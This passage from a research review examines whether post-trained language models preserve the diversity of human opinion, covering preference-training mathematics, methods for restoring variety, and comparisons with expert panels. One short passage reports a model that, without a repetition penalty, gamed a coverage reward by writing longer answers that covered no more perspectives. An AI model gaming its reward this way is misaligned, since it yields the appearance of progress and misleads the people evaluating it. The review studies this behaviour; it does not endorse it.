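Lake and colleagues dispute that the loss of variety is a loss of useful content. They argue that post-training removes irrelevant or unhelpful answers and combines into one longer response information that a base model would spread over several. If five responses from a base model contain two arguments for library fines, one argument against them, a list of opening hours and a fragment of computer code, a single response with all three arguments omits nothing a reader would want.

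The study's evidence that responses gather more views comes from the Llama 2 comparison, in which answers to controversial yes-or-no questions shifted from one-sided to presenting both sides. To test whether anything useful disappears, the study also used 50 open-ended questions, many of them requests for advice, and drew five responses from the base model for each response from the chat model. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how fully the chat response covered the content of each base response, and separately rated how helpful the base response was. When the chat response left out much of a base response, the base response was usually unhelpful. The chat response included most of the content of helpful base responses.

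Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model behave like the chat model without further training. An instruction and three worked examples raised the base model's helpfulness on the yes-or-no questions from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the chat model. The examples also made its responses more alike, producing about a third of the chat model's increase in similarity on those questions and more than half on the open-ended ones. With better examples and a summary of the chat model's answer, the closest of five base-model responses was nearly as similar to a chat response as two chat responses were to each other.

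This suggests that some of a base model's variety comes from uncertainty about what kind of document it is continuing. Fortier and colleagues likewise report that prompting alone could make base models converge on particular answers. A fair comparison should therefore use prompts that make it clear the base model is answering the question, as the interview prompts of Grief-Albert and colleagues do.

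The weakest part of the argument is the helpfulness rating. GPT-4 is a post-trained model, and it may rate a short answer as unhelpful because the answer is one-sided. A blunt statement of a minority opinion could then count as poor content whose loss doesn't matter, though people who hold that opinion might disagree. Lake and colleagues also say that they did not study subjective questions related to identity, which include many of the questions in opinion surveys. They add that their results don't show that models will handle diverse viewpoints properly in high-stakes settings.

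Longer answers can't explain all of the similarity either. GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to the yes-or-no questions averaged 98 words, about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, but were more alike (0.45 against 0.36 on a measure of shared words).

The argument doesn't explain the results for multiple-choice questions or coin flips, because a one-letter reply has no room to combine several views and heads is not a worse answer than tails. It does fit part of the SimBench pattern, since removing implausible answers should help most where people agree.

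The interview study by Grief-Albert and colleagues comes close to directly testing the claim about poor answers. The judge discarded base-model responses that it couldn't match to any option, on average 13 to 21 percent depending on the model, and the base models were still closer to public opinion. The judge may have matched some poor answers to an option and kept them, but they could explain this result only if they happened to resemble Americans' opinions.

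Karouzos and colleagues tested the claim on tasks where a computer can check which answers are correct. They measured variety among all of a model's responses and then among only the correct ones. If post-training only removed errors, the correct responses should be as varied as before. However, 38 percent of the drop in variety remained among correct answers on a set of programming problems, and 83 percent remained on a test of following precise instructions. Removing errors therefore explains much of the loss on some tasks and little of it on others. Researchers can't apply this filter directly to opinions, which have no correct answers to check against.

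In the same study, Think lost 78 percent of its variety on prompts about contested topics. This doesn't prove that its opinions became uniform, because a program that compares texts by meaning can rate opposite opinions as similar. Karouzos and colleagues used another program to look for contradictions and found that Think's answers still contradicted each other often, and Instruct's less often. They could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different points of view or just inconsistency.

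The other studies support Lake and colleagues on one point, that post-trained models seem to keep much of what they learned about public opinion. The evidence is that the larger post-trained models can state percentages more accurately than their base versions. This knowledge helps a user only if the model includes it in its answer.

It is still unknown whether the longer replies represent people better than several base-model replies would. All eight models in OvertonBench were post-trained. A much more direct test of the argument than GPT-4's ratings would be to show OvertonBench's raters one post-trained response and five base-model responses to each question.

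## Why preference training narrows answers, and attempts to prevent it

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when it records exactly how much raters disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this for a model that can give only two answers.

### The two-answer case

Suppose raters compare two responses about library fines. Response A opposes fines, response B supports them, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. Reinforcement learning from human feedback converts these votes into a reward for each response, then trains the model to earn a high reward.

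For the conversion, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a score, r, and assumes that p, the share of raters who prefer A, depends only on the gap between the scores:

p = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Rearranging this gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The gap is about 0.41 for a 60/40 split and 1.39 for an 80/20 split. The gap determines the split, so the rewards still encode how much the raters disagreed.

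The narrowing happens in the next step, when developers adjust the model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model‖starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how much that movement costs. If β were zero, the model should always give A, because even a tiny lead in reward makes A the better choice every time. With a positive β, the best probability for each response is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives

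odds of A = (starting odds of A) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If the model starts out equally likely to give either response, then

probability of A = p^(1/β) / (p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β))

With β = 1, the model gives A 60 percent of the time, matching the raters. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the model's odds of giving A are the raters' odds of 1.5 raised to the tenth power, or about 58, so it gives A about 98 percent of the time.

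| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The result also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same optimum.

Even with β = 1, training preserves the split only if the starting model gave both answers equally often. If it already gave A 60 percent of the time, training would raise that to 69 percent, because the majority's lead would be counted twice, in the starting model and in the reward.

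### Where real training differs

The formula describes the best possible solution, but real training stops after a limited number of steps, so the narrowing may be less extreme than in the table. The formula also leaves out instruction tuning, which accounted for much of the lost variety in the studies that tested models after each training stage.

Raters also judge whole responses, so their choices may not match their opinions. Someone who supports library fines may still prefer a well-written argument against them. If 90 percent of raters prefer a reply that describes both sides to one that takes a side, the formula predicts that the model will almost always describe both sides. The same mechanism could reduce distributional pluralism and increase Overton pluralism, as Lake and colleagues observed in Llama 2.

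In other ways, real training may preserve less disagreement than the derivation assumes. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that typical preference datasets reduce several raters' votes to a single label for the majority's choice. A 60/40 split is then recorded the same way as a unanimous vote. With p = 1, the formula gives A a probability of 100 percent whatever the value of β, so a developer can't recover the split by changing β.

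### Rewarding variety directly

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which does two jobs. KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus entropy, so the penalty discourages responses that were unlikely under the starting model and also encourages varied ones. With a single β, developers who want to let the model move further from its starting point also weaken the incentive to stay varied. Soft preference learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each part its own weight:

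average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The best odds of A are now (starting odds)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α). Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference training. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best split is exactly the raters' 60/40 if the model starts at 50/50, and 61/39 if it starts at 60/40.

In soft preference learning, the ratio α/β acts like a temperature for whole responses. The method makes less likely responses more common without changing which are most likely. Ordinary temperature applies to each token separately, so a long answer has hundreds of chances to include a nonsensical word, and each one can derail the text that follows.

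To test soft preference learning, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on a public dataset of human preferences and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. In all nine pairings, soft preference learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. When DPO also used filters that exclude unlikely tokens, soft preference learning beat every such alternative in only six pairings.

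More varied answers helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest problems from a school-level test, a model trained with soft preference learning found a correct answer within 128 attempts 58 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for one trained with DPO. On medium problems, the DPO model did better, 85 percent to 81 percent.

The test closest to public opinion used 60 political statements. Each model wrote 32 responses to each statement, and GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each response agreed, from 1 to 4. With α/β at 2, the ratings varied more than with ordinary DPO and about as much as with DPO at a temperature of 1.4, which often produced incoherent text. GPT-4o mini rated one such response "strongly agree" even though it ended in a string of unrelated word fragments, so some of the variation at high temperature may be noise.

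This experiment didn't compare the ratings with human answers, so it doesn't show that the model represented people better. The setting was also far from proportional, since an α/β of 2 with β at 0.1 still turns a 60/40 split into 88/12 in the two-answer formula.

Fully proportional training did not work best in practice. Quality fell when α was high, and Slocum and colleagues recommend a value between ordinary training and α = 1. One reason may be that raters in their dataset disagreed 37 percent of the time, perhaps often by mistake. A method that preserves disagreement also preserves any mistakes, and vote shares alone aren't enough to distinguish them from real differences of opinion.

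### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern and colleagues work around the narrowing by training several reward models and giving each a weight. They call the set "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For the library responses, reward models with a combined weight of 0.6 would score A higher, and the rest would score B higher. A developer could train a separate language model on each reward model and pick one at random, by weight, for each conversation. Users would then receive A 60 percent of the time, even if each language model only ever gave one answer.

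A set with one reward model per rater would be calibrated but impractical. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can be nearly calibrated. The number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many raters there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they approximate one by adding reward models one at a time, training each on the remaining errors.

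On four preference datasets, sets of two to four reward models had lower error on new prompts than any single reward model that picks a winner. This is a fairly low bar, because a model that picks a winner must have a squared error of at least 0.16 on every question where people split 60/40. The researchers didn't train the separate language models. Instead, they had each reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed.

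Votes on pairs also can't show how many people put each answer first when there are more than two. Suppose half the town ranks no fines first, fines for adults only second, and fines for everyone third, while the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair of options splits 50/50, and nobody's first choice is to fine only adults. If all six possible orders were equally common, every pair would still split 50/50, but a third of the town would put fining only adults first. Slocum and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that a Bradley–Terry-type model fits everyone's preferences, which in this case would give each option a third of the first choices even in the divided town.

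### Training on survey percentages

Surveys avoid this problem because they record how many people chose each answer. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of Pew questions with the answer percentages of 22 American groups, and trained models on 3,229 questions to reproduce those percentages. The model receives a group's description and a question, and training reduces the KL divergence between the group's percentages and the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters.

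They tested the models on OpinionQA, whose polls they had left out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. These are the average Wasserstein distances, with each model's best prompt as the comparison:

| Model | OpinionQA: best prompt → trained | General Social Survey: best prompt → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 → 0.106 | 0.206 → 0.121 |
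| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 → 0.102 | 0.194 → 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 → 0.096 | 0.175 → 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 → 0.094 | 0.160 → 0.096 |

The distance fell by 32 to 40 percent on OpinionQA and by 34 to 42 percent on the other survey. The paper's headline figure of 46 percent is higher than these numbers support. Sampling error keeps the distance from falling below about 0.03 on either survey, so training Llama 3 70B removed about 40 percent of the avoidable error on OpinionQA and about half on the other survey.

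Suh and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B on age groups, which they had left out of the training data. Training still removed about 45 percent of the model's avoidable error for these groups, nearly the same as for groups in the data. To check that the model was using the group's name, they compared its predictions for one education level with the real answers of the others. The predictions matched neighbouring levels better than distant ones, as people's own answers do. The untrained model showed no such pattern.

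This is strong evidence that a model can learn to estimate American opinion on new questions, and the researchers present it as a tool for piloting surveys. More data would probably help, but slowly. The researchers estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07.

### A low distance with little knowledge of groups

In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (November 2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues showed how a model trained with a similar method can score well while learning little about groups. They had Qwen3 4B read a profile of a real Pew respondent and answer as that person.

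Their own method uses reinforcement learning. It keeps a running count of the answers the model gives for each group and rewards answers that are too rare. If 40 percent of Republicans answered "yes" and the model's simulated Republicans do so 70 percent of the time, "yes" earns −0.3 and "no" earns 0.3. Questions with ordered answers use running totals instead. The model also earns a point for matching the respondent's real answer. Without the group reward, it would do best by always guessing each person's most likely answer.

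Ma and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over groups, and whether the model got the differences between groups right. To check the differences, they took each group's share for each answer and subtracted the overall share, in both the human and the simulated data, then correlated the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 means that the simulated groups differ from the average in the same pattern as the human groups, though not necessarily by the same amount.

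| Method | Divergence, trained questions | Group correlation, trained questions | Divergence, new questions | Group correlation, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the overall shares | 0.007 | 0.00 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Model without extra training | 0.169 | 0.22 | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Training on group percentages | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 0.104 | 0.30 | 0.103 | 0.31 |
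| Reward for accuracy and group shares | 0.068 | 0.33 | 0.088 | 0.33 |

The baseline in the first row does not account for who is answering, and it has the lowest divergence. (On new questions, it uses the real survey results, so no one could use it to make a prediction.) Most groups' answers are evidently close enough to the national ones that a model can score well on every group without distinguishing between them.

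Training on group percentages, which Ma and colleagues adapted from Suh and colleagues, came close to that baseline on divergence but had a lower group correlation than the model without extra training. This does not overturn the SubPOP results. The adaptation used only 174 questions, and each prompt listed up to 12 traits while the target was one randomly chosen group's answers. A Republican's profile would often be paired with the percentages for a region or an income band, which could train the model to give party little weight.

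Adding the group reward reduced divergence by 34.5 percent for new respondents on the questions used in training, and by 14.6 percent on 65 new questions. Accuracy barely changed. The new questions came from the same Pew panel, and some of the same people may have answered them, so the researchers did not test the method on new groups or other organisations' surveys.

### Correcting or combining a model's answers

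Other methods leave the model unchanged. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fit a regression that predicts the human percentage for an answer from the model's percentage. If a model tends to give 60 percent where the human share is 40, the regression also lowers other figures near 60. Across 15 models and three surveys, this raised OpinionQA's alignment score by 16.3 points on average, and one to ten example distributions were often enough. The tests held out questions but not groups or surveys, and the test sets included only about a tenth of the 92 questions.

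Much of the gain may come from removing overconfidence. For the five main models, with no group named, the average score rose from 64.0 to 84.6 when the researchers sampled answers, but only from 80.1 to 85.1 when the models stated percentages. On the World Values Survey, nine of those models' 15 corrected scores were exactly 80.3, although the uncorrected scores had ranged from about 47 to 75. Different models would be unlikely to get the same score if the regression were still using their answers. Most likely, it had learned to predict the same share for every option.

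The correction also improved alignment with some populations and reduced it with others. Averaged over the five models' stated percentages, alignment with Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while alignment with Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6.

*Demographic Pluralism*, published in September 2026, describes a method that needs no opinion data. For each question and country, a model chooses relevant traits, such as age, gender and religion, and builds groups from public population statistics. It then writes several perspectives for each group. A model answers the question from each perspective, and the method averages the probabilities of the answer letters, first within each group and then across groups.

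On GlobalOpinionQA and its health questions, the Jensen–Shannon distance was 8.4 to 26.4 percent lower than for Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines models trained on text from different communities. When the researchers used only one perspective per group instead of several, the distance for one model rose from 0.211 to 0.314 on the questions where they could also check subgroups.

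Averaging many perspectives spreads out the answers, so some of the improvement could come from spread alone. Spread probably isn't the whole explanation, because the method did best on questions where more than 60 percent of people agreed, and an even spread should do badly there. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, which is odd for a method meant to estimate national opinion. The researchers found that larger groups tended to have larger errors, which may explain this.

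They also compared it with a model trained on survey percentages. The test used questions that neither method had seen, but many of the countries were the same. The trained version had a smaller distance with Mistral 7B (0.217 against 0.292) and a larger one with three other models. With Qwen2.5 7B its distance was 0.539, worse than the 0.394 from just asking the untrained model. That result looks more like a failed training run than evidence that survey data doesn't help.

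### Rewarding coverage

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains a model to cover a range of perspectives in its written answers. The model writes a list of perspectives followed by a summary, and a program matches each perspective with at most one from a reference list. The reward depends mainly on how much of the reference list the model covers, and less on whether it avoids repeating itself.

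The smaller part of the reward, a penalty for repetition, was necessary. Without it, the model learned to pursue the reward by writing more. Its responses kept getting longer during training but covered the reference perspectives no better than the shorter responses of a model trained with the penalty.

On new situations from the dataset used for training, Qwen2.5 3B's average score rose from 27.2, when asked for several perspectives, to 46.7 after training, when it no longer needed to be asked. GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, scored 39.2 when asked. The order changed on an adapted version of OvertonBench, which has different questions and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

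| Model | Training dataset's own test | Adapted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training still improved scores on OvertonBench, by 0.03 to 0.09 depending on the model. But the small models no longer led GPT-5.4, so part of their earlier lead probably came from familiarity with the training dataset. A language model wrote that dataset's perspectives and people then reviewed them, so a model can score well on it by learning which perspectives another model tends to list.

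### When the benchmark becomes the target

Santurkar and colleagues warned developers against optimizing indiscriminately for OpinionQA. Holding out questions guards against memorized answers, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned what the benchmark was meant to measure.

A better score may not mean that users get different answers. The regression of Kambhatla and colleagues changes only the numbers a researcher records, so a chatbot that always opposed library fines would still oppose them. SubPOP changes the model, but its tests use survey questions with lettered options. Nobody has checked whether a model trained this way writes more varied or balanced replies in conversation. This doesn't matter to a pollster who wants a forecast, but it would be wrong to advertise such a model as a more pluralistic chatbot.

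Training on one measure also makes the measures left out of training more informative. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, propose checking the relationships between answers as well as the percentages for each question. Suppose the same half of a town wants both to abolish library fines and to extend opening hours. A model could match the percentage for each question but treat the two opinions as unrelated. It would then predict that 25 percent of residents want both, when the true figure is 50 percent. None of the training methods above rewards a model for matching the relationships between answers.

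Developers who train on a benchmark should also report a measure not used in training, along with the score of a baseline that makes the same prediction for every group. For survey predictions, the best check is a poll taken after training ends, which would also show whether the model has learned outdated opinions. For written answers, the best check is a new set of human ratings, because a model trained against one automatic judge may have learned habits that other automatic judges also reward.

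## Comparisons with panels of experts

Experts disagree too, and a few studies compare models with panels of physicians, physicists, finance chiefs and other specialists. Most of these panels are much smaller than a national poll, and their members disagree about very different things.

### Physicians choosing between two treatments

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built ValuePrism, a set of 50 medical dilemmas with two options each. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. The parents want all treatment to continue, but several clinicians think it has become disproportionate. The doctor must either insert a new line into a vein and continue intensive care, or take the baby off the ventilator and provide comfort care. Hospital policy and the law allow both.

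GPT-5.2 drafted 110 candidate cases from examples in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed them and rejected 60, often because the answer depended mainly on clinical evidence. Disagreement over the remaining cases should therefore reflect differences in values.

Twenty-five American physicians chose an option for every case. Twelve leading models from January 2026 answered each case ten times in the role of an experienced physician, at a temperature of 1. They replied in free text, and another model recorded which option each reply recommended.

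The physicians' choices had a median entropy of 0.855, equivalent to a vote of 18 to 7, on a scale where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split. For 11 of the 12 models, the median was zero, so each of them made the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. A model that matched the panel would have picked the less popular option about three times in ten when the physicians split 18 to 7.

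This consistency largely held when Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the cases for three models. Fewer than 9 percent of answers changed, compared with 3 percent when they reran the originals. Reversing the values in a case, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23 percent of answers. The consistency also did not depend on instructing the models to choose, since about 99 percent of replies still recommended one of the options without that instruction.

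The models' answers also didn't vary more on the cases that divided the physicians. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' averaged −0.005, and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Many of the models' entropies were zero, which limits what a correlation can show, but the few cases on which models' answers did vary were evidently not the ones that split the panel. Asking models what share of physicians would choose each option would be a better test of whether they can identify divisive cases.

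Models may reflect disagreement better when they have a way to express it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". Every model chose this answer more often when three human annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and more often still when all three gave different answers. This suggests that models can be somewhat sensitive to a question's difficulty even when their repeated choices don't show it. It isn't distributional pluralism, though, because answering "hard to say" doesn't reproduce the annotators' opinions.

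ValuePrism's main comparison is also asymmetric, because the physicians' entropy measures how much 25 people differ when each answers once, while a model's entropy measures how much one model's own answers vary. A single physician who answered ten times might be just as consistent as the models. Nobody retested the physicians, so it's also unclear how much of the panel's disagreement came from individuals who could have given either answer. The result shows that a model acts like one physician with firm opinions rather than a panel. Such consistency matters more in a model than in a physician because one model may advise a great many patients who would otherwise have seen different doctors.

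The written replies reflected a wider range of values than the recommendations did. Chandak and colleagues adapted OvertonBench's coverage score to measure whether a reply mentions the values on each side. Suppose avoiding harm and doing good favour one option, while fairness and the patient's autonomy favour the other. A reply that mentions everything except fairness covers all of the first side and half of the second, so it scores 0.75. The models averaged 0.86. This test is easier than OvertonBench's, in which people who hold a view judge whether the answer represents it, because a reply gets full credit for mentioning a value even if it goes on to dismiss that value.

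### Different models, different priorities

Each model was consistent, but the models did not all agree. To compare their priorities, Chandak and colleagues used the four principles of a standard medical ethics framework: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). Each option has a tag for each principle, which is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. For each principle, Δ is the first option's tag minus the second's. If the first option promotes autonomy and the second violates it, Δ for autonomy is 2.

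The researchers then looked for the four weights, w, that best explain the choices across all 50 cases:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w(A)Δ(A) + w(B)Δ(B) + w(N)Δ(N) + w(J)Δ(J)

Here p is the share of answers that choose the first option, and the letters are the principles' initials. A large weight for autonomy means that someone tends to pick the option that respects the patient's wishes, even at a cost to the other principles. The last step converts the weights into percentages that add up to 100. These are the results for the physicians as a group and for four of the models:

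| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The models' priorities differed from each other about as much as the physicians' did. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged 0.100 between pairs of models and 0.114 between pairs of physicians, and the difference was not statistically significant. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the pooled physicians than 95 percent of individual physicians were.

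The models were as diverse as the physicians, but their priorities covered a different range. Gemini 3 Pro gave autonomy the most weight of any model, and 17 of the 25 physicians gave it even more. Six models gave it less weight than any physician did. A patient who consulted all 12 models would hear varied priorities but rarely the strong emphasis on patients' wishes that was common in the panel.

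The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad comparison because they depend on how the cases were tagged. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, pairs of them agreed on only 59 percent of tags. Recalculating with the new tags changed the top priority of half the models but largely preserved the ranking of models by distance from the physicians.

The priorities also change between versions. In July 2026, the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave autonomy a weight of 12 percent, about twice as much as GPT-5.2 did. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases. It was also more consistent, giving the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 92 percent of cases, up from 80 percent.

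Chandak and colleagues suggest that doctors could consult several models with different priorities. Results from another field support using different models for this rather than one model in several roles. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models labeled statements in the roles of different experts, and the choice of model affected the labels more than the choice of role. Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.68 to 0.90 for the same model in different roles, but only 0.48 to 0.64 for different models in the same role.

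Disagreement between models is not a reliable sign that professionals disagree. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers rated transcripts of companies' earnings calls. Analysts' forecasts were no more divided after the calls on which the models differed most than after other calls.

### Physicists and philosophers on what science describes

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) simulated a panel of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science. The real panel had rated 30 statements on a scale from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right). Most of the statements concern scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is. Examples are "Electrons exist" and "The imperceptible objects postulated by physics are only useful fictions".

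GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model when the paper came out, answered once in the role of each participant. For physicists, the prompt gave their field, their years of experience, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental and basic or applied. For philosophers, it gave the position they said they preferred in the realism debate.

The simulated means differed from the real ones by an average of 8.4 points per statement for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The largest gap for philosophers was 21.4 points, on a statement that the mathematics of our best theories represents the structure of the world although physics can't tell us what the world is made of. This statement roughly defines structural realism, one of the positions named in the prompts.

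The simulated experts' answers varied much less than the real experts' answers. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average, was 14.7 points lower than the real physicists' and 12.2 points lower than the real philosophers'. Real answers were often spread across the whole scale or piled up at one end, while simulated answers clustered around a middle value. If half a panel answers 90 and the other half 30, a simulation in which everyone answers 60 matches the panel's average but no panelist's answer.

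The ranges around the average answers of real and simulated physicists overlap, so a typical simulated answer would be unremarkable coming from a real physicist. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera argue from this overlap that a human judge would probably be unable to tell the two populations apart. That doesn't follow, because a judge who saw a few hundred answers from each group would notice that one group avoids the ends of the scale.

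The simulated experts were also more coherent, meaning their answers better fit a single position on realism. The coherence score is 50 minus the standard deviation of a person's answers to the realist and anti-realist statements. Someone who accepts every realist statement and rejects every anti-realist one gets the maximum of 50, but so does someone who answers 50 to everything. The simulated experts scored 7.7 points higher than the real physicists and 5.0 points higher than the real philosophers. Their tendency to answer near the middle could account for some or all of this difference.

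Newer models also understate the spread of experts' opinions. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) used models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate 277 real philosophers answering 100 questions from a large survey of the profession. The models worked from profiles that listed details such as each philosopher's specialisms and where they had earned their doctorate. On average, the variance of the real philosophers' answers to a question was 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the models' answers, which means the models' standard deviation was 65 to 83 percent of the real one. Claude came closest to the real spread among the commercial models, and GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o.

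Part of that gap may come from who answered. Philosophers tend to skip questions outside their expertise, and the real philosophers answered 19 percent of the questions, compared with 49 percent for GPT-5.1. People who choose to answer a question probably hold firmer views on it, which would move the real answers closer to the ends of the scale.

Shi and Haupt have better evidence on coherence, because they measured how strongly answers to different questions go together. For example, physicalists, who believe that everything is physical, tend to be atheists, but some are not. The models exaggerated such links and greatly overstated how much specialists in a field agree with each other. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, report similarly tight links between opinions when 28 models simulated ordinary Americans, so the exaggerated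 links are not limited to simulations of philosophers.

Training a small Llama model on philosophers' answers with direct preference optimization made the links between its answers more realistic. But it also cut the variance of its answers by a third, from 0.042 to 0.028, moving it further from the philosophers' variance of 0.062.

### Finance chiefs and economic forecasters

Since 2002, Duke University has asked chief financial officers (CFOs) to rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict 6,075 of these answers by playing the CFO who gave each one. The model received details of the CFO's company and up to 12 of the CFO's earlier answers. It could search the web but was told to ignore anything published after the survey date. Duke has never published individual answers, so the model could not have memorized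 them.

The simulated CFOs averaged 56.6 and the real ones 60.1. Within a typical quarter, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 75 percent of the real one. This ratio was 90 percent for CFOs whose earlier answers were in the prompt and 26 percent for those taking the survey for the first time.

Much of the spread in the better result therefore came from the CFOs' own earlier answers. The model's predictions explained 31 percent of the variation in real answers when it had only a person's earlier answers, about 10 percent when it had the company profile and web search but no earlier answers, and 38 percent when it had everything. A researcher simulating executives who have never taken the survey should expect something like the 26 percent result.

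Predictions can be good even when they have too little spread. Suppose the finance chiefs of mid-sized manufacturers give answers between 40 and 80, with an average of 60, and the model has no other information about them. Predicting 60 for each one keeps the errors small but removes all their disagreement. The CFO data contain a real example of this conflict. Among people answering in the same quarter, a prediction 10 points higher went with an actual answer only about 6 points higher. Moving all the predictions closer to the average would have made them more accurate, although they were already less spread out than the real answers. A simulation that gives a single answer per person usually can't provide both the best guess about each person and a realistic panel.

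*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) provides the most extreme case of a good average with almost no spread. Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks professional forecasters, typically about 56, to predict inflation, growth and unemployment. Iadisernia and Camassa had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of this survey as each of 2,368 invented economists.

The median simulated forecast was about as accurate as the median human one. In the rounds up to 2023, the average error in forecasting the following year's inflation was 0.95 percentage points for the model and 1.00 for the humans. The model may have memorized some of those outcomes from its training data, but its accuracy was broadly similar in six later rounds that the data could not have covered.

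The simulated economists hardly disagreed. Their forecasts of the following year's inflation had a standard deviation of 0.04 points, compared with 0.24 for the humans. Across the economic measures and time horizons with complete figures, their forecasts' spread was 4 to 26 percent of the humans'. Removing the descriptions of the economists made no measurable difference to accuracy.

The researchers' choice of descriptions may have made the forecasts more alike. They kept only neutral descriptions and excluded economists described as optimistic, sceptical or critical of something, traits that might lead to different forecasts. Every simulated economist also received the same press release and economic data. Real forecasters can all read the same press release, but they use different models of the economy and have made different errors in the past. The experiment shows that varied job descriptions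 are not enough to produce varied forecasts, but leaves open what GPT-4o would do with descriptions of competing economic theories.

### Security specialists

The August 2026 study *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* covers people who work in security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks. It compares six models, most of them old or small, with human answers in three ways.

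Each model played six real specialists, ten times each, in a survey about the use of AI in their work. Its answers varied between runs and rarely matched those of the people it was playing. These results are weak evidence of how well the models would represent the profession, because there were only six specialists and they disagreed considerably among themselves.

The second test used a published survey of 20 practitioners about false alarms. Each model produced nearly the same overall distribution every time, but gave too much weight to answers that few practitioners had chosen. This is why the models scored well on Jensen–Shannon divergence but poorly on chi-square.

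The third and most useful test compared the models with eight annual surveys of the industry between 2017 and 2025. The simulated answers did not follow the year-to-year changes in the real ones. They were also no closer to surveys from before a model's training cutoff than to later ones, so the models showed no sign of having memorized the results.

The study concludes that models give moderate, uniform answers where specialists differ. The evidence for uniformity comes partly from the researchers' own reading of the responses, which often repeated general best practice regardless of the role in the prompt. Different models agreed with each other very little in the first test, so any uniformity was mostly within each model.

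### What the experts disagreed about

These results can't go into one ranking, because the researchers simulated experts in different ways and asked them different kinds of question:

| Study | Subject of the disagreement | Who the model played | Spread of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
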